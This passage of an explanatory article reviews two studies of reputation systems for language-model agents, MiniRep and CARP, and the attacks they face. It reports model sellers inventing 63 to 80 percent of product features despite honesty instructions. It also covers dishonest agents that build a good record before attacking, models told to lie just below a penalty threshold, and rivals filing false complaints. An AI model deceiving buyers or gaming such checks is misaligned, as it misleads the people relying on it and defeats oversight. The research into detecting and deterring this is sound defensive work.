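After each question, MiniRep updates the agents' records, including a recent-quality score that falls faster than it rises. A worse answer moves the score 30 percent of the way towards the new value, and a better answer only 8 percent. An agent at 0.97 that starts giving answers with a quality of zero drops below 0.5 after two of them. Under the plain Beta model, a reporter with the same score could tell 31 lies before dropping below 0.5.

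Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods on 100 tasks in each of three subjects. In the attacks, three of the ten agents were dishonest. They varied the mix of models, the choice of dishonest agents and the kind of attack, which gave 112 combinations per subject. The table shows average scores, and the best other method may differ between cells.

| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Under attack: best other method | Under attack: MiniRep |
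|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming, working code | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

MiniRep was clearly better only in mathematics, where it stayed ahead because it was much more accurate before the attacks. It lost nearly five points under attack, while the Beta model lost less than one, falling from 55.25 to 54.37 percent. An equal vote among all ten agents did far worse than either, falling from 59.25 to 43.75 percent.

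In one type of attack, the dishonest agents answered the first 30 questions honestly and attacked on every later one. When these agents ran on the stronger models, the score on programming tasks fell from 83 to 45 percent with an equal vote and from 79 to 75 percent with the Beta model, but rose from 79 to 81 percent with MiniRep. Across eight programming tests with agents that first built a good record, MiniRep beat every other method in five, tied for first in two and lost one.

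MiniRep's detector flagged only about 35 percent of the manipulated answers in mathematics and 10 percent in programming, so MiniRep's results can't depend mainly on catching attackers. The tests used stored answers and skipped the rounds of debate in which a dishonest agent could try to persuade the others. Another model can check a solution to an equation for errors, but many reports on conduct can't be checked that way.

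### Ignoring ordinary complaints

Sometimes a site has only a count of complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated market where language models write product listings and can invent features to win sales. Under competitive pressure, between 63 and 80 percent of the features they added were false, even though they were instructed to be honest. The site can't check the features and sees only complaints, which come from misled buyers and from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake.

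A penalty for every complaint would also punish honest sellers. Yang and colleagues propose a rule they call CARP, which ignores complaints up to a threshold and penalises only the excess:

penalty = s(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of sales that lead to a complaint, τ is the threshold, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and s sets the overall strength. In each round, the seller's reputation recovers part of the way towards 1 and then drops by the penalty. Sellers with a better reputation get more buyers.

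The site sets a threshold by estimating the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, then adding a margin. In the simulation, the normal rate was 5 percent and the threshold was about 7.5 percent. A seller with complaints on 7 percent of sales pays nothing, while one with complaints on 17.5 percent pays for the 10 percentage points above the threshold.

The penalty also rises with reputation. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero for the same complaint rate. They argue that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints. A larger penalty per complaint makes up for this. The site would have to audit some sales to check the assumed size of this effect.

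The markets used real catalogues with nearly 800,000 products. In each market, 30 sellers competed over five rounds, and the researchers averaged results over 30 markets for each of four models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96 percent under the Beta model and 91 percent under a constant penalty. They kept only 89 percent under CARP without the threshold. CARP also had the best combined result for misled buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

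Small sellers may have less protection than these averages suggest. If satisfied buyers complain by mistake 5 percent of the time, an honest seller with 20 sales has about a 26 percent chance of receiving at least two complaints. Two complaints in 20 sales is a 10 percent complaint rate, which is above the threshold.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by steering them away from sellers with low ratings, and on its own it barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the program followed a fall in reputation with a note saying that the seller's last change had hurt its sales and should be reversed. When the note stayed in place, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of the same length had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues interpret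 this as self-interest, but the lasting note also included an instruction not to bring the change back, so some of the effect may come from the models following that instruction.

Sellers might try to lie just enough to stay below the threshold. When the researchers told models to do this, the models misjudged how much they could lie and made up 47 to 77 percent of their added features, so their reputations collapsed. A seller that calculated perfectly could escape any penalty, but would mislead only about 2.3 percent of buyers.

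### False complaints by rivals

Yang and colleagues didn't test CARP against deliberate false complaints, but the formula suggests that it would be vulnerable to them. In their model, satisfied buyers complain only by mistake and at a fixed rate. They leave colluding sellers to future work.

Suppose an honest seller makes 200 sales and receives 10 mistaken complaints, a rate of 5 percent. A rival then buys 20 items and complains about all of them, which raises the rate to 30 out of 220, or 13.6 percent. The threshold protects the seller from the first five false complaints, but the seller is penalised from the sixth onwards. If each purchase costs the rival about $27, the cost of a verified bad review of a $25 product on Amazon, the attack costs around $550. If the site accepts complaints without a purchase, the attack costs almost nothing.

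Raising the penalty with reputation makes this worse. An honest seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much from the attack as one with a reputation of zero, so the most trusted sellers become the most attractive targets. The argument for the higher penalty doesn't apply here, because a rival doesn't complain less often when buyers trust the seller.

A ring could also use false complaints to hide its own lies. If it complained about nearly every seller, the site would overestimate the normal rate of mistakes and raise the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that if mistaken complaints became four times as common, a seller who stayed just below the new threshold could mislead 12.5 percent of buyers instead of 2.3 percent.

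CARP therefore needs a way to decide how much weight to give each complainant. The site could accept complaints only from verified buyers, or weight each complaint by how much known honest members trust the complainant, directly or through others. An influence limit would stop one account from doing much damage, but the site would need later buyers to show whether the complaints were true, and false complaints drive those buyers away.
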